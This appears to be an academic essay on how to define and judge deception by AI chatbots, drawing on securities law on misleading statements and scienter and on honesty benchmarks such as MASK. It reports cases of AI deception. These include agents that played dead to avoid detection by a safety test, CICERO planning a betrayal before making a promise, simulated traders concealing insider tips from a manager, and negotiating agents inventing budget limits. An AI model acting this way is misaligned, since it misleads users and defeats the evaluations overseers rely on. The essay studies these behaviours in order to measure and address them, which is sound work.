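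Which baseline is appropriate depends on what the listener is owed. Nobody expects a weak army to announce its weakness, and a company may keep quiet about many unwelcome facts. A safety test is different because the developer runs it to find out what the system is like. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) mention artificial agents that learned to play dead so that a test designed to eliminate fast-replicating variants would not detect them. If safe and unsafe systems both pass a test every time, a well-informed evaluator learns nothing false from a pass. The evaluator would still want to know that the unsafe systems were passing to avoid detection, but a standard based only on the effect on the listener would not flag this.

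Crediting the listener with too much knowledge creates another problem for the listener test. Suppose a weak signaller defends only some of the time and the observer knows how often.

| How often weak signallers defend | Observer's estimate that a defender is strong |
|---|---|
| Never | 100% |
| One time in ten | 98.9% |
| Half the time | 94.7% |
| Always | 90% |

When a weak signaller rarely bluffs, each bluff misleads the observer badly, because it raises the observer's estimate that the signaller is strong from 90% to nearly 99%. But a weak signaller does not mislead at all if it always bluffs. Fallis and Lewis accept this consequence for a firefly of the genus *Photuris*, whose females imitate the mating signal of another species and eat the males who respond. They think the signal misled males when the mimicry began but stopped misleading them once their response had adapted to the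 mixture of mates and predators.

This would be a bad result for chatbots. If every bank's chatbot praised every product, savers who knew this would ignore the praise, and the test would excuse all the chatbots. Securities law partly accepts such reasoning when it treats puffery as harmless. We could avoid extending it to specific claims by deciding what a reasonable saver may expect, regardless of how often chatbots fail to meet that expectation. Langevoort's presumption that companies are cooperating with their listeners does roughly this. It makes the reasonable listener partly a normative figure, someone entitled to trust the speaker, so a survey of actual savers could not settle what that person would believe.

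The two tests sometimes agree. In a second game from Sahbane and colleagues, the signaller sees which of three equally likely numbers has come up and sends a report to the observer, who bets on the number. Nine times in ten, the signaller does best if the observer bets correctly. One time in ten, it gains more if the observer bets on the next number up, and it can report that number instead. The observer still does best by trusting the report. When the report is false, the probability the observer assigns to the true number falls from a third to a tenth. The signaller intends this, and a reasonable observer ends up further from the truth, so the false report is deceptive under both tests.

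The researchers also applied the formal definition in training, through a check that rejected deceptive strategies. In both games, the agents learned the best honest strategy. A simpler method, which removed the signaller's influence on the observer during training, also worked in the war game, but with it the agent learned nothing in the second game, where influencing the observer is the only way to score. The check on strategies has to run through every possible situation, and it needs a full description of the game, including everyone's payoffs, which nobody can supply for a bank's chatbot.

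### Functional definitions for AI

Most AI researchers who want to avoid questions about minds use a definition close to the biologists'. Park and colleagues define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They do not require an AI system to have beliefs or goals. They look for patterns of behaviour that leave users with false beliefs, and ask whether the system's optimisation for another outcome, such as winning a game or pleasing a user, explains those patterns.

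This definition settles a case that an intent-based definition leaves unclear. The bank's chatbot is engaging in functional deception if training on ratings has taught it to reassure savers by leaving out launch dates and it does so regularly. But the word "systematic" makes the definition hard to apply to a single answer, whereas the listener test requires only that answer and its context. A customer with one transcript cannot show a pattern, although the bank could do so with the thousands it has.

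The definition is also broader than it first seems. Park and colleagues include models that repeat common misconceptions, such as the idea that cracking one's knuckles may cause arthritis, because these models imitate text instead of pursuing truth. They exclude mere confabulation, which they attribute to inaccuracy. But a model can acquire both habits by learning to predict text, so it isn't obvious why one should count as deception and the other as error.

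Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a survey also called *AI Deception*, give a more formal definition with three conditions. First, the receiver's action must bring the signaller an actual or potential gain. Second, the action must be a rational response to what the receiver now believes, given the limits of the receiver's reasoning. Third, that belief must differ from the signaller's own belief, though it need not be false. As they say, the definition avoids attributing intentions to the model, but the third condition still requires us to know what the model believes.

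The three conditions can also, strangely, classify people who were told the truth as victims of deception, as a story by Jean-Paul Sartre illustrates. Pablo Ibbieta's captors want to know where his comrade Gris is hiding. Ibbieta believes that Gris is with his cousins, so he tells the guards that Gris is in the cemetery. Gris turns out to be there, the guards arrest him, and Ibbieta goes free. All three conditions are met, because Ibbieta gained, the guards acted sensibly on what he told them, and their belief differed from his. On the traditional definition, he lied but did not deceive them about where Gris was, and a listener test would find nothing misleading in his answer. Elsewhere in the same survey, Chen and colleagues describe the criterion as whether signals systematically induce *false* beliefs, which would avoid the problem.

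*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out tasks with software tools and then report to a user, comes closer to the listener test. It counts a report as deceptive if it "materially misleads" the user about the task, the agent's actions or their outcome, and it makes no claim about what the agent intended. If an agent says it imported all ten files and the execution record shows eight, the report fails unless the agent later corrects it. An agent passes if it admits it did not finish, or if it relied on a corrupted tool result that it had no reason to suspect. The benchmark does not need to establish intent because the execution record shows what happened, but a judge of financial or medical answers seldom has such a complete record.

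Some kinds of deception seem to require intention. Shi and colleagues separate behavioural deception, which they define by outputs, from strategic deception, which involves a goal, and they place false promises only in the second group. For example, when CICERO, an AI system that Meta built to play the strategy game *Diplomacy*, was playing as France, it agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Park and colleagues stress that CICERO arranged the betrayal before it made the promise, so it cannot simply have changed its plan afterwards.

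Even here, a listener test could treat the arrangement with Germany as the omitted fact. England would reasonably have understood the promise to mean that no such arrangement existed, and the messages show that one did. But the test could not detect deception if a system made a promise it planned to break and left no trace of the plan.

### What behaviour leaves unexplained

Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that researchers infer too much from outputs that look deceptive. He imagines a machine that tosses two coins. The first determines whether it trades on inside information, and the second determines whether it admits to doing so. A quarter of the time, the machine trades and then conceals it. This looks like deceit, but the two tosses are independent, and nothing in the machine makes it conceal the trade because of the effect on the user.

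He reserves "deceit" for a system that misrepresents what it knows, intending to mislead someone and achieve some objective. Before calling a model deceitful, he would check whether it favoured the false answer, whether it did so because the answer would mislead, and where the strategy came from. His experiments on two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, show how answering one of these questions can leave the others open.

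In one experiment he gave the models a factual record and a yes-or-no question about it, and measured how strongly each model favoured each answer before it responded. Language models usually pick their next word partly at random, so a model can favour the true answer and still produce the false one. The sampling settings made a false answer possible in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one response in five was false.

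Another experiment produced better evidence of something like an aim to mislead. The models played a trading agent that had received a secret tip about a merger, and had to say whether they had received non-public information. They leaned further towards concealment when the manager reading the report did not already know about the tip, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. Inaccuracy alone would not explain this difference. But the effect depended heavily on the question's wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen under positive wording, and only 8 and 1 under negative wording.

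He then looked at where the strategy came from. Telling the models to present the trade as the result of public analysis increased their preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with giving them only a motive to conceal. In an exploratory result, a prompt that told the agent to maximise returns made concealment more likely even when it would forfeit the gains, so a model can apparently play a greedy trader without pursuing profit very consistently.

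Shkolnikov concludes that Park and colleagues' definition is useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model misled anyone. This seems right, although the coin machine is not a counterexample to that definition, since the coins are not pursuing any outcome. The listener test is coarser still. If users believed the machine's reports, it would fail the test half the time, because it would also report trades it had never made.

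A saver who has received a misleading answer doesn't need to know which mechanism produced it, but the developer does, because the remedies differ. Changing how the model picks its words may fix an error caused by random selection, but it won't remove a habit that came from the ratings. If the bank instructed the chatbot to avoid mentioning launch dates, the bank should change its instructions. A developer can use the listener test to decide which answers to investigate, but not to choose a remedy. The mechanism may also affect who deserves blame.

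An honesty standard should not require that a deceptive objective originate in the model itself. Shkolnikov's definition of deceit allows the objective to come from outside, and he says he knows of no experiment showing that one originated in a model rather than in its prompt or training. On present evidence, no AI system would count as dishonest under a standard with that requirement.

### The wording of developers' rules

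Developers' honesty rules combine these approaches. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive" anyone it interacts with. Anthropic asks Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, which is a belief-based rule. Its ban on technically true but misleading statements is intent-based. It also asks Claude to volunteer information that a user would probably want, which depends more on the user's needs than on Claude's beliefs.

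The constitution exempts what Anthropic calls performative assertions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, gives the examples of playing devil's advocate or another character. The exemption makes sense because both sides understand that the speaker is not giving its own view. If a user asked for a persuasive essay and then took it for sincere advice, the result of a listener test would depend on whether the mistake was reasonable.

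OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Do not lie" among the rules in a 2025 version. That rule covered intentionally untrue statements and the deliberate withholding of information that would materially alter a user's understanding. The second part resembles a material omission in securities law, except that the withholding must be deliberate.

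*Truthful AI*, the 2021 proposal by Evans and colleagues, relies less on the speaker's mind than either company's rules do. Its definition of an AI lie refers to what selected the statement, much as the biologists' definition does. Park and colleagues cite the paper for a definition similar to their own. Its concept of negligent falsehood doesn't depend on the system's beliefs or aims either.

| Document | Clause | What the clause turns on |
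|---|---|---|
| Claude's constitution | Sincerely assert only what Claude believes | The system's belief |
| Claude's constitution | Do not try to create false impressions, even with true statements | The system's aim |
| Claude's constitution | Volunteer information the user would probably want | The user's needs |
| Model Spec (2025) | Do not make intentionally untrue statements | The system's belief and aim |
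| Model Spec (2025) | Do not deliberately withhold what would materially alter the user's understanding | The system's aim and the impression created |
| *Truthful AI* | Avoid negligent falsehoods | The statement's likely truth and what the system could have recognised |

Both companies' rules cover true but misleading statements, and both describe them in terms of what the model tries to do or does deliberately. That wording suits instructions to a model, but it leaves a gap when someone uses the rules to judge the model's answers. A chatbot that omits the product's launch date because it never considered what the customer would infer has not tried to create a false impression or deliberately withheld anything. To fault that answer, an evaluator would have to drop the words about intent and ask whether a reasonable customer would form a false impression that the chatbot could have foreseen.

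## How law attributes a state of mind to corporations and AI systems

An honesty test based on intent has to specify whose intent counts, a problem courts faced with corporations long before chatbots. Several people may draft and approve a company's press release, and the company has no mind of its own. Investors who sue it under Rule 10b-5 must still prove scienter, a culpable state of mind. Columbia Law Review's *Rule 10b-5* calls determining a corporation's intent "both an unnatural and a necessary exercise". Appeals courts disagree about how to do it. The US Supreme Court accepts imputation, treating an employee's acts or knowledge as the company's, but Erickson (2024) notes that the Court has not addressed corporate scienter.

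### Whose mind counted at Tellabs

In December 2000 Tellabs, which made equipment for fibre-optic networks, announced that its new TITAN 6500 switching system was "available now". It added that sales of the older TITAN 5500, which made up more than half of its total sales, would keep growing. When an analyst asked in March 2001 whether demand for the 5500 showed any weakness, the chief executive, Richard Notebaert, said no. Investors who later sued alleged that the company's largest customer had halved its orders for the 5500 in January. They also alleged that Tellabs was shipping customers tens of millions of dollars' worth of 5500s they had not requested, and leasing extra storage space for the returns. Tellabs shipped no 6500s before June 2001, when it announced a major drop in revenue. Its shares fell from a peak of $67 to just under $16.

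The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, had already accepted that the investors adequately alleged false and material statements. After the Supreme Court sent the case back in 2007, Judge Posner (2008) had to decide only one question in *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Inc*, which was whether their allegations pointed strongly enough to scienter, the state of mind required for securities fraud.

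Posner's discussion of the word "available" shows how the two issues differ. Most investors would have understood it to mean that the 6500 was ready to ship, but Tellabs suggested that it might have been jargon for being ready to take orders. If so, Posner wrote, the statement was false as investors reasonably understood it, but because of a misunderstanding, not fraud. He found this explanation highly implausible because Tellabs had also said that customers were "embracing" the 6500. Under a listener test, the investors' reasonable understanding would have been enough to make the statement misleading.

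The narrowest approach to corporate scienter considers only the state of mind of the person who made the statement. That would have been enough here, since Notebaert made nearly all the false statements, and Posner thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that he did not know about the problems with his company's two main products.

A broader approach also considers the state of mind of people who helped to produce the statement. Under the Sixth Circuit's *Ansfield et al. v. Omnicare et al* (2014), the relevant people are the speaker and anyone who authorised, prepared, reviewed or approved the statement, or supplied information for it. They also include senior managers and directors who ratified, tolerated or recklessly disregarded the statement afterwards. The scholars who devised this list had included the corporation itself, but the court left out that "highly theoretical" part.

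In Posner's examples, a company lacks scienter if a clerk accidentally overstates earnings and executives repeat the figure in good faith, even if the executives were careless. It also lacks scienter if an employee inflates the figures to hide his own embezzlement, because he is not acting for the company. But if an employee knowingly supplies false figures to help the company, the company would probably be liable, although Posner did not have to decide this.

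The contested "collective" approach goes further and attributes to the company the combined knowledge of its employees. The table applies the three approaches to Tellabs and to some invented variations on it.

| Who knew that demand for the 5500 was collapsing | Speaker only | Speaker and those who helped produce the statement | Collective knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebaert | Scienter | Scienter | Scienter |
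| A sales manager who gave Notebaert false figures to help the company | No scienter | Scienter | Scienter |
| A warehouse manager who handled the returns and had no part in the statements | No scienter | No scienter | Scienter |
| Nobody, though one office knew about the returns and another about the lost orders | No scienter | No scienter | Possibly scienter |

Investors would have read the same words in all four cases and drawn the same conclusions.

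The main argument for the collective approach is that a company could otherwise protect itself by preventing its departments from talking to each other. Posner objected that routinely imputing employees' mistakes could give a corporation a state of mind that none of its employees had. The Sixth Circuit worried that a company might become liable for a claim about a product because a junior employee in another country had contrary information.

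In recent decisions, courts have mostly refused to pool what different employees knew into a single corporate state of mind. Proskauer's *Corporate Scienter Requires Link Between Employees with Knowledge and the Alleged Misstatements* describes a case about surgical gowns in which the Second Circuit required some connection between the employees who knew of the problem and the company's public statements. In a case that the law firm Goodwin (2026) describes, the court instructed the jury that a single corporate official must have had the guilty state of mind.

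Posner's best-known example doesn't require pooling what different employees knew. Suppose General Motors announced that it had sold one million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. Investors might be unable to name anyone who knew the truth. But such a dramatic announcement would have needed approval from officials who knew enough about the company to recognise the falsehood, so someone senior must have known. Under this reasoning, investors don't have to name the guilty individual, but there must be one. Appeals courts disagree on whether investors must identify that person in their complaint, and Ligansky (2024), in *Speech Without Speakers*, calls the barriers to pleading corporate scienter artificial.

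The Seventh Circuit reached the opposite result on a similar accusation in August 2026. In *Hunter v. Elanco Animal Health Incorporated*, Judge Pryor (2026) considered a company that had allegedly pushed more stock onto distributors than vets and farmers wanted. One distributor held at least 100 days' worth, when 45 to 60 was typical, while executives told analysts that underlying demand was strong. Pryor thought it was a close call whether some of these assurances were misleading, but she did not decide the question because the evidence of scienter was too weak. Product returns had fallen from 0.6% of revenue to 0.2%, so the executives could realistically have hoped their strategy was working. At Tellabs, the huge number of returns had suggested an attempt to hide weak demand.

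Elanco's investors also lost their Section 11 claims, even though Section 11 does not require scienter. A&O Shearman's *Seventh Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Putative Class Action* (2026) explains that these claims rested on the same alleged conduct as the fraud claims, so they had to meet the stricter pleading rules for fraud.

### Looking for scienter behind a chatbot

*Can AI Act With Scienter?* raises the problem of attributing a state of mind when AI drafts company disclosures. Someone at the company can read a draft disclosure before it goes out, but nobody normally reads a chatbot's answer before the customer does.

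A court that considered only the speaker's mind would have no human speaker to examine for the savings answer. Under the broader approach, if a manager had told the chatbot not to mention launch dates, the court could examine that manager, who helped produce the answer and presumably knew why the dates were left out. If the model had learned from people's ratings to leave them out, the court would find no such person.

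Posner's reasoning about General Motors also fails here because it depends on senior people having approved the announcement. A chatbot could tell a saver that the bank has a million branches without any executive hearing of it. But it would be reasonable to infer that executives knew if the same falsehood had appeared in the bank's weekly error reports for months.

Pooling has the opposite problem. Someone at the bank certainly knew when the product launched, so the bank would have scienter almost every time its chatbot left out an important fact in its own records, which would leave little of the scienter requirement.

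### Ayres and Balkin's objective standards

Ayres and Balkin would replace the search for a guilty mind with two methods that courts already use when intentions are missing or hard to discover.

One approach is for courts to presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Under the other, where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, courts would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program acted reasonably. If the law already holds humans to a stricter duty than reasonable care, the same duty would apply when they use AI. For example, a company that uses AI to act as a fiduciary, someone legally bound to serve a client's interests, would owe the client the highest level of care. Ayres and Balkin want to prevent people from reducing their duty by replacing a human agent with a program.

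Ayres and Balkin apply this to defamation. Suppose someone asks a language model to list a person's crimes, and the model invents several. A public figure who sued a human author would have to prove actual malice, meaning that the author knew the claims were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. They think it makes no sense to ask whether a language model acted with actual malice. They also reject the comparison with a careless journalist, because we expect journalists to investigate before they publish, and language models do not work that way. Instead, they compare the model to a defectively designed product.

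The designer would have to choose training material carefully, build filters, test for defamatory output and update the system as new problems appeared. It would also have to warn users of elevated risks, but a warning would not excuse careless design. When one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third offers it to the public, each would have duties suited to its role. People who publish the output remain subject to ordinary defamation law, with some adjustments. Someone who writes a prompt to get damaging material about a public figure, true or not, would count as acting with actual malice.

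The presumption of intent is the weaker half of Ayres and Balkin's proposal. The legal rule they cite for it treats people as having wanted a result if they *knew* it was certain or substantially certain to follow. Many foreseeable results are much less certain than that, and what a chatbot knows is hard to establish. Ayres and Balkin would use the presumption "where necessary", but they don't rely on it for defamation.

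Under that rule, the law would also presume that the chatbot giving the savings answer intended to suggest a long payment record, because a saver who hears about a spotless record will foreseeably imagine a long one. The intent-based definition would then give nearly the same verdicts as the listener test, but calling an effect "intended" would no longer describe anything about the chatbot.

Ayres and Balkin's point that programs cannot be frightened into silence does not extend to companies. A bank that fears lawsuits might make its chatbot refuse all questions about safety, and savers would then lose good answers along with misleading ones. They reply that the law generally protects speech to the same degree whether the speaker's rights or the listener's are at stake. A better answer is that under a negligence standard, a bank that took reasonable care would not be liable for the mistakes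 that remained.

### Gervais and Nay's case for attributing intent

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay propose keeping the concept of intent and applying it to some AI conduct. They regard intent in law as a tool for allocating responsibility that was never simply a report on someone's mental state. In a 1954 case, for example, a court enforced a man's signed agreement to sell his farm, even though he said he had been joking, because of what his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed to the buyer. Under Gervais and Nay's proposal, the law would attribute an AI system's conduct to the people and companies behind it, much as employers answer for their employees, without punishing the system or making it a legal person.

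They propose five factors for deciding whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional:

- how far the system chooses its own actions and methods
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its design encourages people to rely on it
- whether its behaviour is too opaque for anyone to explain
- whether it operates in a high-risk field such as finance, or among vulnerable people such as children

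The same conduct might count as intentional in a claim for compensation but not in a criminal trial.

Their evidence for the first two factors comes from two experiments. In one, an AI agent had to build a small web service with a login system while the researchers caused failures such as missing software and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. In the other, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. One was told to keep the cost down and the other to maximise revenue. Nobody had told the agents to bluff, but they invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

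The negotiations are the more relevant evidence, because an invented budget ceiling is a specific falsehood that could win a better price. Gervais and Nay describe such tactics as consistent but don't report how often they occurred. The agents may also have been imitating negotiations in their training text. It would help to know whether they bluffed less when a bluff could not work. Shkolnikov made a similar comparison in experiments with a simulated trader, changing what the trader's manager already knew.

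The 50 trials are weaker evidence. Even if the agent changed its goal 6% of the time, about one in 20 sets of 50 trials would show no change. An agent that sticks to the task in its prompt may also just be following instructions. Gervais and Nay acknowledge that they tested only selected behaviours in controlled settings. They also disclose that Claude Code, an AI coding tool, designed and ran the experiments with little human direction and made the preliminary evaluation.

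The factors are hard to use as an honesty standard. The savings chatbot operates in finance and encourages reliance, but it answered one question and had no obstacles to overcome. Gervais and Nay assign no weights to the factors, so two judges could easily disagree about whether its answer was intentional. Opacity is an especially odd factor because the less anyone understood a system, the easier it would be to treat its conduct as intentional. Counting opacity makes sense if the aim is to stop companies from avoiding responsibility for systems they cannot explain, but opacity is not evidence that the system was trying to mislead anyone.

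Gervais and Nay present their view as an alternative to denying that AI can have intentions, and cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of that denial. In practice the two pairs disagree less than this suggests, since both hold humans responsible and allow the law to attribute intentions to AI. They differ more over simple systems. A chatbot that picked from prewritten answers would score low on autonomy and persistence, so Gervais and Nay would have less reason to call its conduct intentional. Ayres and Balkin would still ask whether the bank had taken reasonable care.

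### Judging the developer and judging the sentence

Suppose the bank tests its chatbot on thousands of questions, gives it every product's launch date and corrects the errors it finds. The chatbot still tells one saver about a product's spotless record without mentioning its launch date. The answer is misleading, although the bank may have taken reasonable care. A rival bank releases a chatbot without testing it, and the chatbot happens to tell a saver that the product is a month old. The rival was careless, even though that answer misleads nobody.

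| Approach | What it examines | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Securities law on misleading statements | The statement | What would a reasonable investor understand? |
| Securities law on scienter | People connected to the statement | Did any of them know the truth or recklessly disregard it? |
| Ayres and Balkin | People who design, deploy and use AI | Did they take reasonable care, or more where the law requires it? |
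| Gervais and Nay | The AI system's conduct and how people deployed it | Should the law treat the conduct as intentional for this purpose? |

Ayres and Balkin support judging the developer's care. Neither they nor Gervais and Nay propose a listener test for an AI system's sentences. Gervais and Nay come closest with the farm case, but the court in that case used the buyer's reasonable understanding to decide whether the parties had a contract. Gervais and Nay's reliance factor concerns the design of the whole system rather than the meaning of a particular answer.

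Ayres and Balkin mention the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in December 2023. It would have replaced scienter with strict liability for securities violations involving AI, unless the person responsible had taken "reasonable steps" to prevent them. A court could still have used the reasonable investor's understanding to decide whether an AI-written statement was misleading, but it would then have examined the company's precautions instead of anyone's state of mind.

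Judging a developer's care also requires some way to count misleading answers. If the bank's chatbot answers 100,000 questions a month and one answer in a thousand is misleading, it gives 100 misleading answers a month. Whether the bank should have done more depends partly on what it would cost to reduce that number. But if the bank counted only false statements, it would miss the savings answer, and it could appear careful while its chatbot kept telling savers about the spotless record.

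## Experiments on what models believe and intend

A rule against asserting what one believes to be false can govern AI systems only if someone can find out what they believe. Researchers usually try to find out by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when nothing is at stake. These experiments can identify many plain factual lies, but they are weaker evidence about intent, and most don't test for true statements that mislead.

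### How MASK separates lies from errors

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that many tests developers present as measures of honesty mostly measure knowledge. A model that knows more facts makes fewer false statements, so it scores better even if it is just as likely to lie. MASK, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, compares a model's statements with its own beliefs instead of with the truth.

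Each item tests a proposition with a known answer, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The researchers ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms, and add two related questions if the proposition has a yes-or-no answer. A model that contradicts itself counts as having no belief about the proposition. In a separate conversation, the model receives a "pressure prompt" that makes a false answer useful. A hypothetical example is a request to write a press release for a politician who claims to have almost ended poverty. A second language model identifies the answer each reply commits to, and a program compares the results.

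| Neutral answer: was the rate above 5%? | Answer under pressure | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Honest | Accurate |
| Yes | No | Lie | Accurate |
| No | No | Honest | Inaccurate |
| No | Yes | Lie | Inaccurate |
| Yes | Evasive | Not a lie | Accurate |
| Inconsistent | No | Not a lie | No clear belief |

The second and third rows contain the same false sentence, but one model is lying and the other is making an honest mistake. In the fourth row the model says something true and still counts as lying, like Sartre's prisoner, who was trying to mislead the guards when he accidentally sent them to the right cemetery. "Belief" here means only the answer a model gives consistently when it isn't under pressure. Ren and colleagues leave open whether models believe things in the human sense.

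The benchmark tested 30 models on 1,500 items, 1,000 of which are public. Grok 2 lied on 63% of items, GPT-4o on 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). So the benchmark seems to measure something other than knowledge.

The automatic labels are fairly reliable. People who labelled 150 examples by hand agreed with them 86.4% of the time. The researchers also took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked whether it had just lied, and its answers agreed with the benchmark in 83.6% of clear cases. This second check is weaker evidence than its agreement rate suggests, because a model that rereads its reply can notice a falsehood even if it was unaware of it when replying.

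The headline "honesty score" is 100% minus the lie rate, so evasions and missing beliefs count in the model's favour. Together they make up about 25–35% of responses, according to Scale Labs' *MASK*, the page that hosts the benchmark's leaderboard. Suppose a model lies on 40 items out of 100, answers honestly on 30, evades on 20 and has no clear belief on 10. Its honesty score is 60%, or 56% if we leave out the items without a belief. A model with no stable beliefs would score 100%. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) therefore adds a "normalized" score that counts only the cases where the evaluators could identify the model's belief.

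Recent scores vary widely. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, gives honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. The Code World Model, built for programming, scored about 45%, compared with 88.3% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a lie rate of 27% on a modified version of MASK, down from 43% for Grok 4.

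SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* then gives a dishonesty rate of 1.9% for Grok 4.6 and 0.67% for Grok 4.5. These figures aren't comparable with the 27% because they come from "MASK-Rectified", which no longer counts a reply as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. Whether a developer meets its safety commitments can depend on what a test counts as a lie. The LessWrong forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that xAI set a threshold of 50% dishonesty and a week later announced a coding model with a rate of 71.9%.

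### The guard who reassures the President

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind ask whether a role-playing model lies, which is one of the main questions they raise about such experiments. They wanted examples that anyone could confidently label as deceptive or honest, and concluded that researchers do not yet have enough.

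In one MASK prompt, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. After an incident that nobody else knows about, the President arrives and asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave him its word that they were, which MASK would count as a lie. But the reply also described the guard snapping to attention, his rigid posture and his steady voice. Someone really trying to fool the President would not narrate his own posture, and Smith and colleagues think Gemini was probably writing fiction.

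In 27% of the items on the leaderboard, as in the guard example, the prompt supplies the facts, and the evaluators skip the neutral questions because they assume the model believes what it has just read. The only evidence that the model playing the guard believes there was an incident is the same prompt that gives it the role of guard.

Smith and colleagues tested how realistic the MASK system prompts seem to models. They showed several Google models these prompts, along with prompts real users had written for working applications, and asked whether each was likely to occur in deployment. All the models except Gemma judged most categories of MASK prompt much less plausible than the real ones. Because that question might itself have suggested that something was artificial, the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what job the person who wrote each prompt probably had. It often guessed AI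 safety or machine-learning researcher for the MASK prompts but seldom did so for the real ones.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove the models had the same suspicion while answering. Ren and colleagues had also tried to prevent the problem by having people write the prompts and excluding obviously fictional settings. Still, the stage directions in the guard's reply are hard to explain if the model thought the scene was real. Smith and colleagues have the same doubt about a popular test in which the model plays a trading agent with an inside tip, the kind of scenario Shkolnikov used.

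In another test, the user asked a multiple-choice question, said the right answer would help him build a weapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt his plan. A model trying to fool the user would presumably not have told him. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemma was trying to refuse while obeying the demand for a letter.

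Under a listener test, whether the listener could tell that the model was acting matters more than whether the model thought it was. A user who wrote the White House scene knows that it is fiction, so the guard's assurance misleads nobody. But a bank could give its chatbot hidden instructions to play Sam, an adviser with 20 years of experience, and Sam could tell a saver that he has watched a product perform well for years. The model may treat Sam as a character, as it treated the guard, but the saver hasn't seen the instructions and would reasonably believe him.

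### Habits and tactics

Even when nobody is role-playing, a misleading reply need not involve a plan to mislead. Smith and colleagues adapt a scheme from research on animals to distinguish three levels of deception:

- **Passive deception** needs no behaviour at all. A stick insect fools predators because of the shape of its body.
- **Conditioned deception** is a reaction to circumstances, either innate or learned. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened. A dog may whine at the door as though it needs the toilet because whining has got it into the garden before.
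- **Tactical deception** depends on the effect on someone else's mind. A poker player bluffs because she expects her opponent to believe that she has a good hand.

The dog and the poker player both cause a false belief that benefits them. To tell them apart, one has to change what the other party believes and see whether the behaviour changes. The poker player will stop bluffing if she learns that her opponent can see her cards. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it is probably acting from habit rather than from a theory about its owner's beliefs. The formal definition of intent that Sahbane and colleagues applied to their war game relies on a similar comparison, as did Shkolnikov's trading experiment.

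We could run this experiment on the savings chatbot. In one version the customer mentions that the product launched last month, and in the other she doesn't. If the chatbot cites the spotless payment record only to the customer who seems unaware of the launch date, that is some evidence that it uses the record as a tactic. If it cites the record to both, it probably learned to say reassuring things about products.

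Smith and colleagues want to detect only the tactical kind, because they are concerned with advanced systems that might pursue their own goals by deceiving their developers. A model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably just giving a learned response, so they would not want to use it as an example of strategic deception. They think the lower levels can also do harm. Flattery, for instance, can reinforce a vulnerable user's delusions, but they note that developers can measure it from behaviour and train against it without establishing whether the model intended anything. Developers could presumably do the same for most misleading answers from a bank's chatbot.

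### Gemini, told that it is Qwen

MASK assumes that a model which believes something in a neutral conversation still believes it under pressure. Ren and colleagues tried to ensure this by excluding prompts that offer "new evidence" for the false claim. Smith and colleagues show that a prompt may change a model's beliefs in less obvious ways.

They gave Gemini, Google's model, a system prompt stating that it was Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Gemini then said it was Qwen and kept saying so under ordinary questioning, although strong contrary evidence could change its answer. After a MASK prompt, by contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing and describe itself nearly always made it identify itself as Gemini again. The models they tested also found the Qwen prompts far more plausible than the MASK ones.

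Smith and colleagues think that telling Gemini plainly that it was Qwen may have changed what it believed about itself. They doubt that it was just being very obedient, because "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect, and neither did telling it to pretend to be more outlandish characters. If its belief did change, "I am Qwen" was false but sincere, and a test that compared it with Gemini's usual answer would wrongly classify it as a lie.

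It is hard to say what would settle the matter. Smith and colleagues use a practical definition in which a system believes something to the extent that supposing it does lets us predict its behaviour. This works quite well with animals because we can usually guess what they want. If a dog wants food and walks to the cupboard, it probably believes there is food inside. With a language model, we are unsure what it wants as well as what it believes. We also can't easily check its words against its actions, as we can when a man says a bridge is safe but drives ten miles to avoid it. When a chatbot contradicts itself, we have only two pieces of text to compare. Smith and colleagues suggest that agents might be easier to study because they act as well as talk.

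A listener test avoids this problem. A user who asks which company made the chatbot and is told "Alibaba" ends up with a false belief, whatever Gemini believed. If the operator wrote the prompt, the operator is the obvious one to hold responsible.

### Testing for known falsehoods instead

Because intent is hard to establish, some researchers use a belief-based definition of lying and test only whether a model knowingly says something false. Models say false things for many reasons, so examples of lying in this sense are easier to collect than examples of strategic deception. Smith and colleagues consider the approach promising but argue that all three difficulties they identified also apply to it.

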